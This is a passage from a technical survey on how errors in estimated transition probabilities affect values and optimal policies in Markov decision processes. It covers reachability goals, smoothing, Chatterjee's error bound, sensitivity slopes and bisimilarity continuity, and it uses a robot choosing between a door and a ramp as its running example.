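They also prove a lower bound on how far apart two policies can be when all transition probabilities are rational. For each state and action, take the least common denominator of the next-state probabilities, and let m be the largest of these. The values of a policy solve a system of linear equations, and by Cramer's rule each value is a ratio of two determinants. Multiplying the equations through by the denominators turns the determinants into integers of limited size. Two fractions with denominators of at most N are either equal or differ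 by at least 1/N². It follows that the values of two policies, with their differences summed over all states, are either the same or differ by at least

(2m)^(−2·|A|·|S|) · 2^(−2·|S|),

where |A| and |S| are the numbers of actions and states. For the true door in the near tie, m = 5000, and with two actions and three states the bound is about 10^(−50). The actual gap is 0.067, so the bound is extremely pessimistic here. The experiments of Palasamudram and colleagues suggest that this is common. On a model of the dining philosophers, a standard test problem about shared resources, their learning algorithm settled on an optimal policy in its second stage, while its bounds on the value began to converge only around the sixteenth.

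A large gap protects against errors in the values of policies, but not necessarily against errors in the transition probabilities. In the example with the invented transition, the gap is 0.9, the largest of the three, but an error of 0.0001, or even one billionth, in one probability is enough to overcome it.

### Failure at one MDP and failure across all of them

The invented transition is enough to show that reachability goals are not robust. If the true door has u = v = 0, then for every delta above zero there is a delta-close model with u above zero and v = 0. Every optimal policy in that model pushes at the door forever, and the loss is 0.9. So no delta works for this MDP when epsilon is below 0.9. This failure is pointwise, meaning it occurs at a single true MDP.

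The missed transition is different. If we hold the true door fixed at u = 0.0001 and v = 0, some accuracy is good enough. For an error delta smaller than u, the model's door has a probability of at least u − delta of letting the robot through and at most delta of tipping it into the trap. Its value in the model is therefore at least 1 − delta/u. The model's ramp has value at most 0.9 + delta. The planner correctly chooses the door whenever

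1 − delta/u > 0.9 + delta,

which holds for any delta slightly below u/10. With u = 0.0001, an error below about 0.00001 costs the planner nothing.

However, the required accuracy depends on u, which the planner does not know. If u were one hundred-millionth, the error would have to stay below about one billionth. For any delta fixed in advance, a model with u = 0 is delta-close to a true door with u = delta and v = 0, and a planner who trusts that model loses 0.1. This is a uniform failure, meaning that no single delta works for all MDPs. It occurs even among the doors with u above zero and v = 0, although for each of these doors some delta works.

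A guarantee whose delta depends on the true MDP is of little use to a planner who has only the model, unless the planner also knows something about the true MDP, such as a lower bound on u. Alur and colleagues draw the same distinction for learning, where the number of samples in a PAC guarantee must not depend on the unknown probabilities.

The two kinds of failure are connected, because if no single delta works for a memoryless policy's value at every MDP with the same states and actions, that value must jump at some MDP. This follows from the Heine–Cantor theorem. The possible transition probabilities form a closed and bounded set, and a function that is continuous everywhere on such a set is uniformly continuous, so one delta works at all its points. (Yang and colleagues use the theorem in the same way for functions that score individual runs.) The value of "always door" jumps at u =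 v = 0, and the doors that need ever greater accuracy are those close to this point. A common delta exists if we exclude everything near the point, for example by requiring that u be at least 0.01, but excluding the point alone is not enough because doors with arbitrarily small u remain.

Discounted goals avoid both failures because the simulation lemma bounds the planner's loss by 2d·gamma/(1 − gamma), where d is the model's total variation distance from the true transition probabilities, and this bound does not otherwise depend on those probabilities. With gamma = 0.99 and d below 0.00025, the discounted loss is at most 0.05 in every MDP, regardless of how many states it has or how rare its transitions are.

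The accuracy of u/10 was enough for the missed transition only because the model represented the trap correctly. If a model may contain any new transition, a reachability goal fails the definition of robustness at almost every MDP, since it fails wherever some policy is more than epsilon below the best. For example, a model could add a tiny chance of reaching the target to every action. Every policy would then have value 1 in the model, so even the worst policy in the true MDP would be optimal there. A planner might still happen to choose a good policy, but the values in the model wouldn't help it choose.

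## Which transitions are possible, and the error bounds once that is known

### What counting does to the support

Whether a model invents transitions or misses them depends largely on how the planner estimates it. The simplest method is counting. If the planner tries an action N times in some state and the next state is s′ in K of those tries, the estimated probability of moving to s′ is K/N. A model built this way never contains an impossible transition, because the count of an impossible transition is always zero. It can, however, lack a possible one. N tries miss a transition of probability p with probability

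(1 − p)^N,

which is close to e^(−pN) when p is small. For p = 0.0001, the planner needs about 69,000 tries to see the transition at least once with 99.9% confidence. To see a thousand such transitions with the same overall confidence, about 138,000 tries of each action are enough. The number of tries grows only slowly with the number of transitions, but in inverse proportion to p.

A planner who does not know p has to bound it from the observed tries. If N tries have not produced a transition, then at 99.9% confidence its probability is below about 6.9/N. After a million pushes at the door without a fall, v could still be 0.000006, and no number of pushes can show that v is exactly zero.

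A model built from raw counts can miss a transition, as in the three-error comparison, but it cannot invent one. The effect of a missed transition depends on where it leads. Suppose the true door has u = 0.001 and v = 0.0002, so that its value is 0.833, and someone returns the robot to the start whenever it gets through or falls. The probability that the robot never falls in 5,000 pushes is 37%. In that case the counted model almost always has u above zero and v = 0, so it gives the door the value 1. The probability that the robot never gets through is 0.7%, and the counted model then gives the door the value 0.

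If the planner keeps trying every action, every possible transition eventually appears in the counts, and from then on the counted model has the right support. A planner who knows a lower bound on p_min can calculate how many tries are enough, and some learning algorithms rely on such a bound.

### Adding pseudo-counts

Laplace smoothing is a common way to avoid zero estimates. It adds a small pseudo-count α to every count. With |S| states, the estimate becomes (K + α)/(N + α·|S|). *Mixing time estimation in reversible Markov chains from a single sample path* (2017) uses smoothing to make every entry of the estimated transition matrix positive, so the estimated chain can reach any state from any other. Smoothing is harmless in this way when the true chain can also reach any state from any other.

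Smoothing can be disastrous with a reachability goal, because it also gives the robot a way out of the trap. After a million observed steps in the trap and with α = 1, the estimated probability of moving from the trap to the target is 1/1,000,003. If the planner smooths every action, every policy reaches the target with probability 1 in the model. More data brings each estimated transition probability closer to the true one, but the estimated value of every policy stays at 1.

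Christ and Yannakakis (2022) describe the same effect in *The Smoothed Complexity of Policy Iteration for Markov Decision Processes*, which studies how many rounds policy iteration needs after small perturbations to the numbers in an MDP. If the perturbation also affects transitions of probability zero, every policy reaches the target with certainty and "the problem has disappeared". They therefore perturb only the positive probabilities. They argue that the application usually determines which transitions can occur, whereas the exact probabilities may well be estimates. Chatterjee makes a similar case for systems described by many variables, where an engineer typically knows which variables a step can change but has to estimate how often it does so.

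A planner with this knowledge can restrict the smoothing to possible transitions. If an action has k possible next states, the estimate for each of them is (K + α)/(N + kα), and all other estimates stay at zero. The model then has the right support from the beginning, but its values can still be far off. If the robot has got through the door S times and fallen F times, the estimated value of "always door" is

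(S + α)/(S + F + 2α).

The estimate stays at 1/2 until the robot has succeeded or fallen at least once, even after a million pushes. After five successes and no falls, α = 1 gives 0.857, so the planner chooses the ramp, while α = 0.1 gives 0.981, so the planner chooses the door. The pseudo-count loses its influence only as successes and falls accumulate, which takes a long time when u and v are small.

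### A bound on the error in the value

Chatterjee proves that the error in the value is small if the two MDPs have the same support and the model error is small compared with p_min. Let n be the number of states, delta the model error, and p_min the smallest positive probability in either MDP. If V is the best achievable value in one MDP and V′ the best in the other, then from every state s

|V(s) − V′(s)| ≤ (1 + delta/p_min)^(2n) − 1.

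The same bound holds for the value of any fixed memoryless policy. For small errors, the right-hand side is approximately 2n·delta/p_min. (Chatterjee takes p_min from only one of the MDPs. In that case a probability of p_min could fall to p_min − delta in the other, and delta/(p_min − delta) should replace delta/p_min, as it does in the paper's appendix.)

The theorem covers parity goals, which include reachability and safety and can express any goal in linear temporal logic. When a goal is translated into an automaton, n is the number of states in the product of the MDP and that automaton. A deterministic automaton leaves the transition probabilities and their errors unchanged, so a more complicated goal only increases the exponent.

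Solan (2000), in *Continuity of the Value in Stochastic Games*, had already proved that the value is continuous when the support is fixed, meaning that if models with the same support as the true game converge to it, their values converge to the true value. The result covers games in which two players with opposed interests choose actions and receive payoffs forever, without discounting. Reachability in an MDP is the special case in which one player has no choices and the payoff is 1 at the target, where the run stays, and 0 elsewhere. Chatterjee added a bound on the error and extended the result to parity goals.

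Even when the support is known, no single model accuracy keeps the value error small in every MDP. Suppose a true door has u = v = t and a model has u = 2t and v = t. For every positive t, the two doors have the same support and the model error is t, but the value is 1/2 in the true MDP and 2/3 in the model. The bound is consistent with this gap because delta/p_min equals 1 here. A planner who also knows a lower bound on p_min, such as 0.01, can compute a single delta that is small enough for all such MDPs with the given number of states.

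### Why the bound holds

The proof works with relative errors instead of absolute ones. Let r be the smallest number such that no transition probability differs between the two MDPs by a factor of more than 1 + r. If the same transitions are possible in both MDPs, r is at most delta/p_min. If one MDP has a transition that the other lacks, r is infinite and the proof gives no bound.

For a fixed memoryless policy, a formula due to Freidlin and Wentzell expresses the value without any subtraction. Solan and Vieille (2018), in *Perturbed Markov Chains*, explain it in terms of graphs. Let C be the set of states from which the chain can reach the target, leaving out the target itself. Choose one outgoing transition for each state in C, and multiply the probabilities of the chosen transitions. Discard every choice that contains a cycle. In those that remain, following the chosen transitions from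 any state in C eventually leads out of C. The value of a state s is then

(sum of the products for choices that lead from s to the target) / (sum of the products for all remaining choices).

Under "always door", C contains only the start. The robot moves from there to the target with probability u and to the trap with probability v. Staying put is a cycle, so we discard it. The formula gives u/(u + v), as before.

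Now suppose that the door leads to a hall, from which the robot reaches the target with probability c and wanders back to the start with probability b = 1 − c. C now contains the start and the hall, and three choices have no cycle:

| From the start | From the hall | Product | Leads from the start to |
|---|---|---|---|
| hall | target | u·c | target |
| trap | target | v·c | trap |
| trap | start | v·b | trap |

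The value is therefore u·c/(u·c + v·c + v·b), which simplifies to u·c/(u·c + v). Solving the value equations gives the same answer.

Each product has at most n factors, so if every factor changes by a ratio of at most 1 + r, the product changes by a ratio of at most (1 + r)^n. A sum of positive terms cannot change by a larger ratio than its terms do, so the same limit applies to the numerator and the denominator. The value is their quotient, so it changes by a ratio of at most (1 + r)^(2n). Since no value exceeds 1, the original and changed values differ by at most (1 + r)^(2n) − 1.

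It is essential that the formula has no subtraction, because subtraction could turn a small relative error into a large one. For example, raising 0.501 by 1% makes the difference 0.501 − 0.5 about six times as large.

The bound for Markov chains extends to MDPs. If the policy that is optimal in the MDP with the higher value is used in the other MDP, its value drops by at most the bound, and the other MDP's optimal policy does at least as well. For parity goals, Chatterjee gives each state its own discount factor, which acts as a chance of stopping there. The value is still a ratio of polynomials with non-negative coefficients, and the resulting bound does not depend on the discount factors. The discount factors can therefore tend to 1, a limit in which the simulation lemma gives no useful bound.

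For a reachability goal, the formula involves only the states in C, so the exponent can be 2|C| instead of 2n. For the robot at the door, this reduces the exponent from 6 to 2.

### How close the bound comes to the actual error

Chatterjee uses a random walk to show that the bound has the right order of magnitude. The states are the integers from 0 to 2m. The walk starts at m and stops at either end, and the target is 0. If each step goes towards the target with probability 1/2, the value is 1/2. If that probability is 1/2 + delta, the value is approximately 1/2 + m·delta for small delta. The error in the value therefore grows in proportion to the number of states, as it does in the bound.

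For m = 10 and delta = 0.001, the value rises from 0.5 to 0.51. With 21 states and p_min = 0.499, the theorem bounds the change by 0.088, which is about nine times the actual change.

In this example p_min is always close to 1/2, so a slower walk is needed to test the dependence on p_min. Suppose the walk moves up or down with probability p each and otherwise stays where it is. If the probability of moving towards the target rises by delta and that of moving away falls by delta, the value changes by approximately m·delta/(2p). Chatterjee's bound for a long walk is approximately 4m·delta/p, which is eight times as large for every p. So when errors are small, no bound that depends only on n, p_min and delta can be smaller than Chatterjee's by more than a constant factor.

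The walk is also a counterexample to a bound in Solan's working paper, which limits the relative error in the payoff to the relative error in the transition probabilities, with no exponent. With m = 10, the transition probabilities change by 0.2% and the value by 2%. The continuity theorem still holds, because (1 + r)^(2n) tends to 1 as r tends to 0 for any fixed n.

Even a new transition can have little effect. Solan and Vieille consider a chain that alternates between state 1 and either state 3, with a small probability q, or state 2. They add a transition from state 3 to state 2 with probability η. Bounds based on the ratios of all the probabilities are useless here, because one probability rises from zero. Yet the long-run share of time spent in state 3 falls only from q/2 to q/(2 + qη). With q = 0.01 and η = 0.001, this is a relative change of 0.0005%.

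Their theorem requires small relative errors only for transitions that the chain uses often enough, compared with how often it leaves its most isolated set of states. But the theorem assumes that the chain can get from every state to every other, so it doesn't cover chains with a trap. In those chains, even a very unlikely escape matters, as in the earlier ramp example.

### Choosing a policy from the model

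The planner's loss is at most the model's undervaluation of the truly best policy plus its overvaluation of the planner's. With the same support, each is at most (1 + r)^(2n) − 1, so the loss is at most twice that. Requiring it to be no more than epsilon gives Chatterjee's condition

delta ≤ (p_min/2) · ((1 + epsilon/2)^(1/(2n)) − 1).

Under this condition, every memoryless deterministic policy that is optimal in the model is epsilon-optimal in the true MDP. The factor 1/2 in front of the bracket allows for a lower smallest probability in the other MDP, so the planner can use the model's known p_min instead of the true one. But the planner still needs a bound on the model error, and cannot tell before collecting data how small the model's p_min will be.

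For n = 10, p_min = 0.01 and epsilon = 0.1, the condition requires delta to be at most about 0.000012. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, the probability that a frequency from N tries is off by more than delta is at most 2·e^(−2N·delta²). To estimate one transition probability to within 0.000012 with 95% confidence, the planner needs about 12 billion tries of the action. When epsilon is small, the permitted delta is approximately p_min·epsilon/(8n), so the number of tries quadruples if p_min or epsilon halves or if the number of states doubles.

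Much of this sampling comes from requiring the same absolute accuracy for every probability. The proof requires only a relative error of at most 0.0024. By the normal approximation, this takes about 64 million tries for a probability of 0.01 and about 640,000 for a probability of 0.5. Rare transitions still account for most of the tries, but the total is nearly 200 times smaller.

The robot's problem is simple enough to compare the condition with the exact answer. Suppose the ramp is the better choice. To guarantee that the planner chooses it, it is enough to set epsilon just below the gap between the values of the ramp and the door. If the model has the right support, the exact tolerance in the table is the largest model error that cannot make the planner choose the door.

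| True door | Gap | Tolerance from the theorem | Exact tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = 0.02, v = 0.01 | 0.233 | 0.000093 | 0.0068 |
| u = 0.001, v = 0.0002 | 0.067 | 0.00000055 | 0.00008 |

The theorem is stricter than necessary by a factor of about 70 for the first door and 150 for the second. For the second door, a factor of 3 arises because the exponent counts the target and the trap, although the robot makes no choices there. Another factor of 12 arises because the bound assumes that every probability has a relative error as large as that of v, the rarest transition, and that these errors compound. An error of delta changes the door's value by at most about delta/(u + v). The remaining factor of 4 comes from halving p_min and from allowing for as large an error in the ramp's value as in the door's, although the ramp's value is off by at most delta.

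Sample sizes differ even more. Hoeffding's inequality requires about six trillion pushes at the second door with the theorem's tolerance, and about 290 million with the exact tolerance. But if the planner already knows the ramp's value, about 70,000 pushes are enough to choose correctly with a probability of about 95%. Only pushes that move the robot affect the door's estimated value, and about one push in 833 moves it. In 70,000 pushes the robot moves about 84 times. The door will look better than the ramp if at least 90% of those moves are successes, which has a probability of about 5%. Errors in u and v matter only if they change the ratio of u to v, and a bound on the largest single error cannot take this into account. The theorem therefore shows that some accuracy is always enough, but it is a poor guide to how much data a particular problem needs.

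### How long it takes to get there

The value does not depend on how long it takes to reach the goal, so someone planning an experiment or waiting for the robot also needs to know how model errors affect the expected time.

Boone (2025), in *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes*, gives a bound for two Markov chains with the same support in which every state can reach every other. Let D be the largest expected number of steps from any state to any other in one chain, D′ the corresponding number in the other, and d the largest total variation distance between their next-state probabilities. Then

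D′ ≤ D + d·D·D′.

The derivation resembles that of the simulation lemma. Fix a destination, and let h(s) and h′(s) be the expected numbers of steps from s to it in the two chains. At any other state, h(s) = 1 + Σ P(s, s′)·h(s′), and the same holds for h′ and P′. Subtracting gives

h′(s) − h(s) = Σ [P′(s, s′) − P(s, s′)]·h′(s′) + Σ P(s, s′)·[h′(s′) − h(s′)].

The first sum is at most d·D′, because h′ lies between 0 and D′. The second is the average difference at the next state of the first chain. Expanding that difference in the same way adds a term of at most d·D′ for each step until the chain reaches the destination. This takes at most D steps on average, so the total is at most d·D·D′. The shared support ensures that D′ is finite. If D′ were infinite, the inequality could hold trivially.

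If d·D is below 1, rearranging gives D′ ≤ D/(1 − d·D). So if the error d is at most 1/(2D), the time at most doubles. Boone uses this result to analyse an algorithm that learns to maximise long-run average reward.

The same argument applies to the robot's expected time to leave the start, 1/(u + v), and the bound can be exact. Suppose the door has u = 0.02 and v = 0.01, but its model has u = 0.015 and v = 0.005. The total variation distance is 0.01, and the expected number of pushes rises from 33.3 to 50. The bound is also 33.3 + 0.01 · 33.3 · 50 = 50.

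When the expected time is long, a bound based on relative errors is better. Solan and Vieille state a second formula of Freidlin and Wentzell, which expresses expected times as ratios of polynomials with non-negative coefficients. Applying the argument behind Chatterjee's theorem to this formula shows that a relative error of r changes the expected time to leave C by a factor of at most (1 + r)^(2|C| − 1).

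Suppose a robot has to climb ten stairs in a row, succeeds on each with probability 0.5, and slips to the bottom whenever it fails. It needs 2,046 attempts at a stair on average. If the probability of success is 0.495 instead, it needs about 2,240. Here d is 0.005 and d·D is about 10, so Boone's inequality gives no upper limit. The relative error in the probabilities is about 1%, and the bound based on it is roughly 2,480 attempts.

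Boone's bound is tighter for a door with u = 0.02 and v = 0.000001. If a model doubles v, the relative error is 1, so by the ratio argument the expected time could double from 50 pushes to 100, while by Boone's argument it could change by at most about 0.0025 pushes. Boone's limit is so small because the absolute error is tiny and the robot leaves the start quickly.

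## Measuring the sensitivity of a given model

Bounds based on p_min must cover every MDP with the same number of states, so they are often far too pessimistic for a particular one. A planner who has a specific model and policy can instead compute how much the policy's value depends on each transition probability.

### The first-order formula

Fix a memoryless policy. Let P be the transition probabilities under this policy in the model, P′ those in the true MDP, and Δ = P′ − P the errors. For each state, the errors sum to zero, because both sets of probabilities sum to 1. As before, C is the set of states from which the chain can reach the target, leaving out the target itself. Suppose that the model's traps are also traps in the true MDP. For a state s in C, subtracting the two value equations gives

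V′(s) − V(s) = Σ Δ(s, s′)·V′(s′) + Σ P(s, s′)·[V′(s′) − V(s′)].

The second sum is the average difference at the next state. Expanding that difference in the same way, over and over, adds one copy of the first sum for every visit to a state in C. Let n(s) be the expected number of visits to s in the model, starting from the initial state. Then

V′(start) − V(start) = Σ n(s) · [Σ Δ(s, s′)·V′(s′)],

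where the outer sum runs over the states s in C and the inner one over the next states s′. This equation is exact, but it contains the unknown true values V′. If the errors are small, V′ is close to V, and the planner can use

change in value ≈ Σ n(s) · [Σ Δ(s, s′)·V(s′)].

The expected numbers of visits are the entries of the fundamental matrix (I − Q)^(−1), where Q contains the transition probabilities within C. The (s, t) entry of Q^k is the probability of being in state t after k steps from state s. Summing these probabilities over all k ≥ 0 gives the expected number of visits to t from s, and the matrix sum I + Q + Q² + … equals (I − Q)^(−1).

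In a model of the door with u = 0.001 and v = 0.0001, the value is 0.909 and the robot is at the start 1/(u + v) ≈ 909 times on average. If v rises by a small amount η, the probability of staying at the start falls by η. On each visit, probability η then moves from a next state worth 0.909 to one worth 0, which lowers the value by 0.909·η. Over 909 visits the loss is about 826·η, so the slope of the value in v is −826. The slope in u is only 83, because getting through the door (worth 1) is only slightly better than staying at the start (worth 0.909). On the ramp, moving probability from the target to the trap changes the value at a rate of 1, since the robot takes the ramp only once.

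### When the linear prediction fails

If the true v is 0.0002 instead of 0.0001, the linear formula predicts a change of −0.083, and the exact change is −0.076. The prediction gets worse as the error grows:

| Error in v | Linear prediction | Exact change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | −0.0083 | −0.0082 |
| 0.0001 | −0.083 | −0.076 |
| 0.001 | −0.826 | −0.433 |
| 0.01 | −8.264 | −0.819 |

For an error η in v, the exact change is the linear prediction divided by 1 + 909·η. The prediction is therefore accurate only if the error times the expected number of visits is well below 1. It can also underestimate the change, so it is not a safe bound. For example, if the true v is 0, the value rises by 0.091, while the linear prediction is 0.083.

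The formula fails at u = v = 0, where the expected number of visits is infinite. It also doesn't account for an escape from the trap, because the trap is not in C. The ramp's slope is only 1, but such an escape would raise the ramp's value from 0.9 to 1. Before computing any slopes, a planner should therefore list the sets of states, other than the target, in which a run can stay forever, and consider whether the model might lack a transition out of them.

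### Condition numbers

A condition number summarises the slopes as the largest possible change in the result per unit of error, for small errors. Su and Rosenblum (2013), in *Asymptotic Bounds for Quantitative Verification of Perturbed Probabilistic Systems*, introduced condition numbers for reachability probabilities. They measure the error in one state's next-state probabilities by the sum of the absolute differences, which is twice the total variation distance. An error of size D can move at most D/2 of probability from one next state to another, and the worst case moves it from the most valuable next state to the least valuable. In the notation above, the condition number for the state s is therefore

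n(s) · (highest V(s′) − lowest V(s′)) / 2,

where s′ ranges over the possible next states. For the door this is about 455. If several states have errors, the planner multiplies each state's condition number by the size of its error and adds the results.

One experiment concerns a frog that hops between four rocks, starting on each with equal probability. It succeeds if it reaches the fourth rock without landing on the third, which happens with probability 0.5. The frog visits the first rock 0.625 times on average before the outcome is settled, and its chance of success from the next rock can be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the condition number for hops from the first rock is 0.3125. For errors of size 0.004 in these hops, the predicted change in the probability of success is at most 0.00125. Moving 0.002 of probability from the third rock to the fourth produced this change, but taking 0.001 from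 each of the first two rocks and adding 0.001 to each of the last two had no effect.

Their other experiment uses Zeroconf, a protocol in which a new device picks a network address at random and sends up to four messages to check that no other device is using it. The probability of avoiding a clash is 0.999, and the condition number is only 0.0078. With an error of size 0.006 in how often messages get lost, the predicted change was 0.000047 and the actual change was 0.000048. Su and Rosenblum therefore describe the predictions as adequate but not rigorous. Their method perturbs only probabilities above zero, so it does not cover new transitions.

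Condition numbers have a longer history for stationary distributions, which describe the share of time a chain spends in each state in the long run. *A Critical Account of Perturbation Analysis of Markov Chains* (Abbas, Berkhout and Heidergott, 2016) compares several of these numbers. For a chain that switches between two states with probabilities p and q, one of them is 1/(p + q), which has the same form as the robot's expected number of pushes. The bounds they give hold for errors of any size, but assume that every run ends up in the same set of states, so they don't cover a robot that can end up in either the target or the trap.

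### Where to collect more data

A large slope matters less if the planner already knows the probability accurately. *Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains* (Badings, Junges et al., 2023) gives the example of a vehicle that crosses several types of terrain and may slip on each. Its expected travel time is 21.62 steps, but a model estimated from a small number of samples gives 25.51. The travel time is most sensitive to the probability of slipping on terrain 4, with a slope of 23, followed by terrain 1, with a slope of 16. But the estimate for terrain 4 uses 60 samples, while the estimate for terrain 1 uses only 12.

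To account for this, they put an interval around each estimate and compute an upper bound on the travel time. They then differentiate this bound with respect to the sample sizes. One more sample on terrain 1 lowers the bound by about 2.74 steps, while one more on terrain 4 lowers it by only 0.07. The model is in fact most wrong on terrain 1, where the estimated probability of slipping is 0.50, twice the true one.

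The robot's planner can do a similar calculation. After N pushes, the standard error of the estimate of v is about √(v/N), and multiplying it by the slope gives a standard error of 8.3/√N in the value. The same calculation for u gives 2.6/√N. Uncertainty about v therefore contributes about three times as much error as uncertainty about u, even though u is ten times as large. The combined standard error is about 8.7/√N, so estimating the door's value to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes roughly 116,000 pushes.

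### Computing slopes for large models

In many models, the same unknown probability, or parameter, such as the chance of slipping on one type of terrain, appears in several places. *Gradient-Descent for Randomized Controllers under Partial Observability* (Heck, Spel and colleagues, 2021) differentiates the value equations with respect to each parameter. This requires solving one system of linear equations for the values and another for each parameter's slope. Badings and colleagues avoid most of this work with a linear program that directly finds the k parameters with the largest slopes. For a model with 1.28 million states and 1,000 parameters, computing the solution took 15 minutes. They estimate that computing all 1,000 slopes would take about ten hours, but finding and computing the largest took 26 minutes.

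If only the value from the initial state matters, solving two linear systems is enough for any number of parameters. One system gives the values V, and the other gives the expected visits n. The first-order formula then combines V and n to give the slope for each parameter.

For still larger models, *Log-Derivative Trick for Parametric Markov Chains* (Gall, Hasuo and Seiller, 2026) estimates slopes by simulation. The method uses the fact that the derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm. A run that gets through the door after k failed pushes has probability (1 − u − v)^k · u, and the derivative of its logarithm with respect to v is −k/(1 − u − v). The planner simulates many runs, records this number for each successful run and 0 for each fall, and takes the average. The average converges to the slope, −826. After 10,000 runs, or about 9 million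 simulated pushes, its standard error is about 9.

The sampling method does not need to store the whole model. On generated models with about 260,000 states, an exact solver took more than 200 seconds to compute the slopes. Sampling a million runs was faster, with a relative error of about 1.3%. The computation required depends on the length of the runs rather than the number of states. This is a disadvantage for models like the door, whose runs become longer as it becomes more fragile.

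Sampling also cannot detect the effect of a transition that has probability zero in the model. Gall and colleagues exclude this case by requiring the derivative of a transition probability to be zero wherever the probability is zero. Suppose a planner ignores this condition and applies the method to a door with u = 0 and v = 0.0001. Every simulated run ends in the trap and scores 0, so the estimated slope in u is 0, although the true slope is 10,000. The first-order formula also gives 10,000 if its sum includes the start, which is not in C when u = 0.

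### The value as a function of unknown probabilities

Parametric model checking treats unknown probabilities as symbols and returns the value as a ratio of two polynomials. For "always door", the result is u/(u + v). The planner can evaluate this ratio for an error of any size, as long as the support stays the same.

This works best with few parameters. The formula can grow exponentially with their number, even for chains without cycles (*Fine-Tuning the Odds in Bayesian Networks*, 2021). Gall and colleagues put the practical limit for the best symbolic tools at a few dozen parameters.

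Finding the worst case is easy when a parameter affects only one state. *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (2016) shows that the value then has the form f/(1 − g), where f and g are linear in the parameter. Such a function is monotonic, so its highest and lowest values occur at the ends of the parameter's range. If u = 0.001 and v lies between 0 and 0.0003, the door's value lies between 0.769 and 1.

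When several states share a parameter, increasing it can first lower the value and then raise it. *Are Parametric Markov Chains Monotonic?* (2019) gives a chain whose value is 0.79 at p = 0.3, 0.75 at p = 0.5 and 0.91 at p = 0.9. The slope, 2p − 1, is zero at p = 0.5, but an error of 0.4 there can raise the value by 0.16, so the slope alone can make p seem to matter less than it does. Deciding whether the value ever changes direction is hard in general. According to *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (2022), it is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers.

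### When the planner can change the policy

So far the policy has stayed fixed. A planner who will learn the true probabilities before acting can choose a new policy, so they need to know how the best achievable value changes.

Kern, Simroth and Zähle (2019), in *First-order sensitivity of the optimal value in a Markov decision model*, study this question for problems with a deadline. They are motivated by transport planning, where models often omit rare events for lack of data. They replace the transition probabilities P by (1 − ε)P + εQ, where Q can describe an event that the model omits, and compute the derivative of the optimal value at ε = 0. If the derivative is small, adding the event to the model is not worth the effort, but if it is large, the planner should consider collecting data on the event. They also compute the derivative for a planner who keeps the old policy.

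With finitely many states and actions, the best value is the maximum of the values of finitely many policies, so for a small change in the model only the currently optimal policies matter. If there is just one, the best value has the same derivative as the value of that policy. If several are tied, the best value changes at the rate of whichever tied policy gains most or loses least.

In the robot's choice between the ramp and the door, the best value and the value of "always door" diverge after a small change in v. In the model with u = 0.001 and v = 0.0001, the door is best and both values have a slope of −826 in v. The ramp becomes equally good when v reaches 0.000111, and the best value stays at 0.9 for any larger v. If the true v is 0.0002, the best value is only 0.009 lower than in the model, while the value of "always door" is 0.076 lower. The difference of 0.067 is the planner's loss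 from choosing the door in this near tie.

When events are rare, the sensitivity depends on the deadline. If u = v = 0, the probability of getting through the door within H pushes has a slope of H in u. This slope grows without limit as H increases, which reflects the jump in the value when there is no deadline. With u = 0.001 and v = 0.0001, the slopes level off once H is much larger than 909.

### Transitions that cannot affect the best value

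Some probabilities do not need to be estimated accurately. *Reduction Techniques for Model Checking and Learning in MDPs* (Bharadwaj, Le Roux and colleagues, 2017) calls the next-state probabilities of an action in a given state irrelevant if no change to them affects the best value, as long as their support and all other probabilities stay fixed. This is a much stronger condition than a slope of zero. When the door is worth 0.909, small changes to the ramp's probabilities do not affect the best value, but these probabilities are still relevant because a larger change could make the ramp the better choice.

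Three kinds of irrelevant probabilities are easy to find from the graph alone:

- Inside an end component, the agent can get from any state to any other with certainty, so all its states have the same value whatever the probabilities.
- In a trap, the value is always 0.
- Where the agent can reach the target with certainty, the value is always 1.

A door with u > 0 and v = 0 belongs to the last group. Neither the exact value of u nor the ramp's probabilities matter. This holds only if the support is right, because if the true u is 0, the robot can reach its goal only by the ramp.

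Bharadwaj and colleagues add a method for finding actions the agent never needs. Suppose the robot first has to cross a lobby, where it may wander between several spots but always reaches the start eventually. The probabilities in the lobby cannot affect the best value. To detect this, the algorithm makes the actions at the start available directly from the lobby, since the robot can reach the start with certainty. It then removes an action if the alternatives are at least as good for every choice of probabilities with the same support.

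Two graph tests can establish this. An action cannot beat the alternatives if every path from it to the target goes through one of them, or through something worse. Action a is at least as good as action b if, after taking a, the agent can make sure it reaches the target or a state where it can do at least as well as with b. The algorithm repeats these tests until it finds nothing more to remove, which takes polynomial time. It is not known whether the algorithm finds all irrelevant probabilities.

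In a model of Zeroconf, standard reductions cut the number of state-action pairs from 553 to 530, and the new method cut it to 59. The new method also sped up learning for a robot on a 10 × 10 grid with obstacles. It cut the number of pairs from 400 to 8, and the learning algorithm needed about 730,000 steps instead of 11.7 million. With standard reductions alone, 102 pairs remained and the algorithm needed 7.8 million steps.

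### Testing whether similar states stay similar

Verification tools often shrink a model by merging states that behave identically. Two states are bisimilar if they have the same label and the same probabilities of moving to each group of bisimilar states. Merging them is correct in the model but can be a mistake if the model is slightly wrong. For example, a model might contain two broken doors that have the same label and never open. If one of them actually opens with probability 0.000001 at each step, a robot at that door eventually gets through, while a robot at the other never does.

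The bisimilarity distance introduced earlier measures such differences, and Fatmi and colleagues prove exactly when it is continuous. The distance is a reachability value in a larger model whose states are pairs of original states. The goal to be avoided is a pair with different labels. For each pair, a policy chooses a joint distribution over the two next states that preserves the transition probabilities of each original state.

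A joint run can reach a pair of states with different labels, the two runs can meet in the same state and stay together from then on, or they can continue forever with equal labels but without meeting. Only the last case can make the distance discontinuous, because a tiny error can then have endless chances to separate the labels, as with the two broken doors. The distance is continuous exactly when some policy makes the two runs meet with probability 1 minus the distance, which leaves no probability that they continue forever without meeting.

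Their algorithm starts with a list of the bisimilar pairs that no policy can bring together with certainty. It then adds any pair for which every optimal way of drawing the next states has a positive probability of reaching a pair on the list. When it can add no more, the distance is discontinuous for the pairs on the list and continuous for all others. Each check is a minimum-cost flow problem, and the algorithm runs in polynomial time.

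Fatmi and colleagues implemented the test in the model checker PRISM and ran it on a laptop. The table gives some results for models where the distance is discontinuous for some pairs. The last column includes pairs with different labels, whose distance is always 1.

| Model | States | Time for the distance | Time for the continuity test | Pairs with continuous distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retransmission protocol, first property | 143 | 156 s | 253 s | 22.9% |
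| Retransmission protocol, second property | 173 | 21.5 s | 18.2 s | 8.3% |
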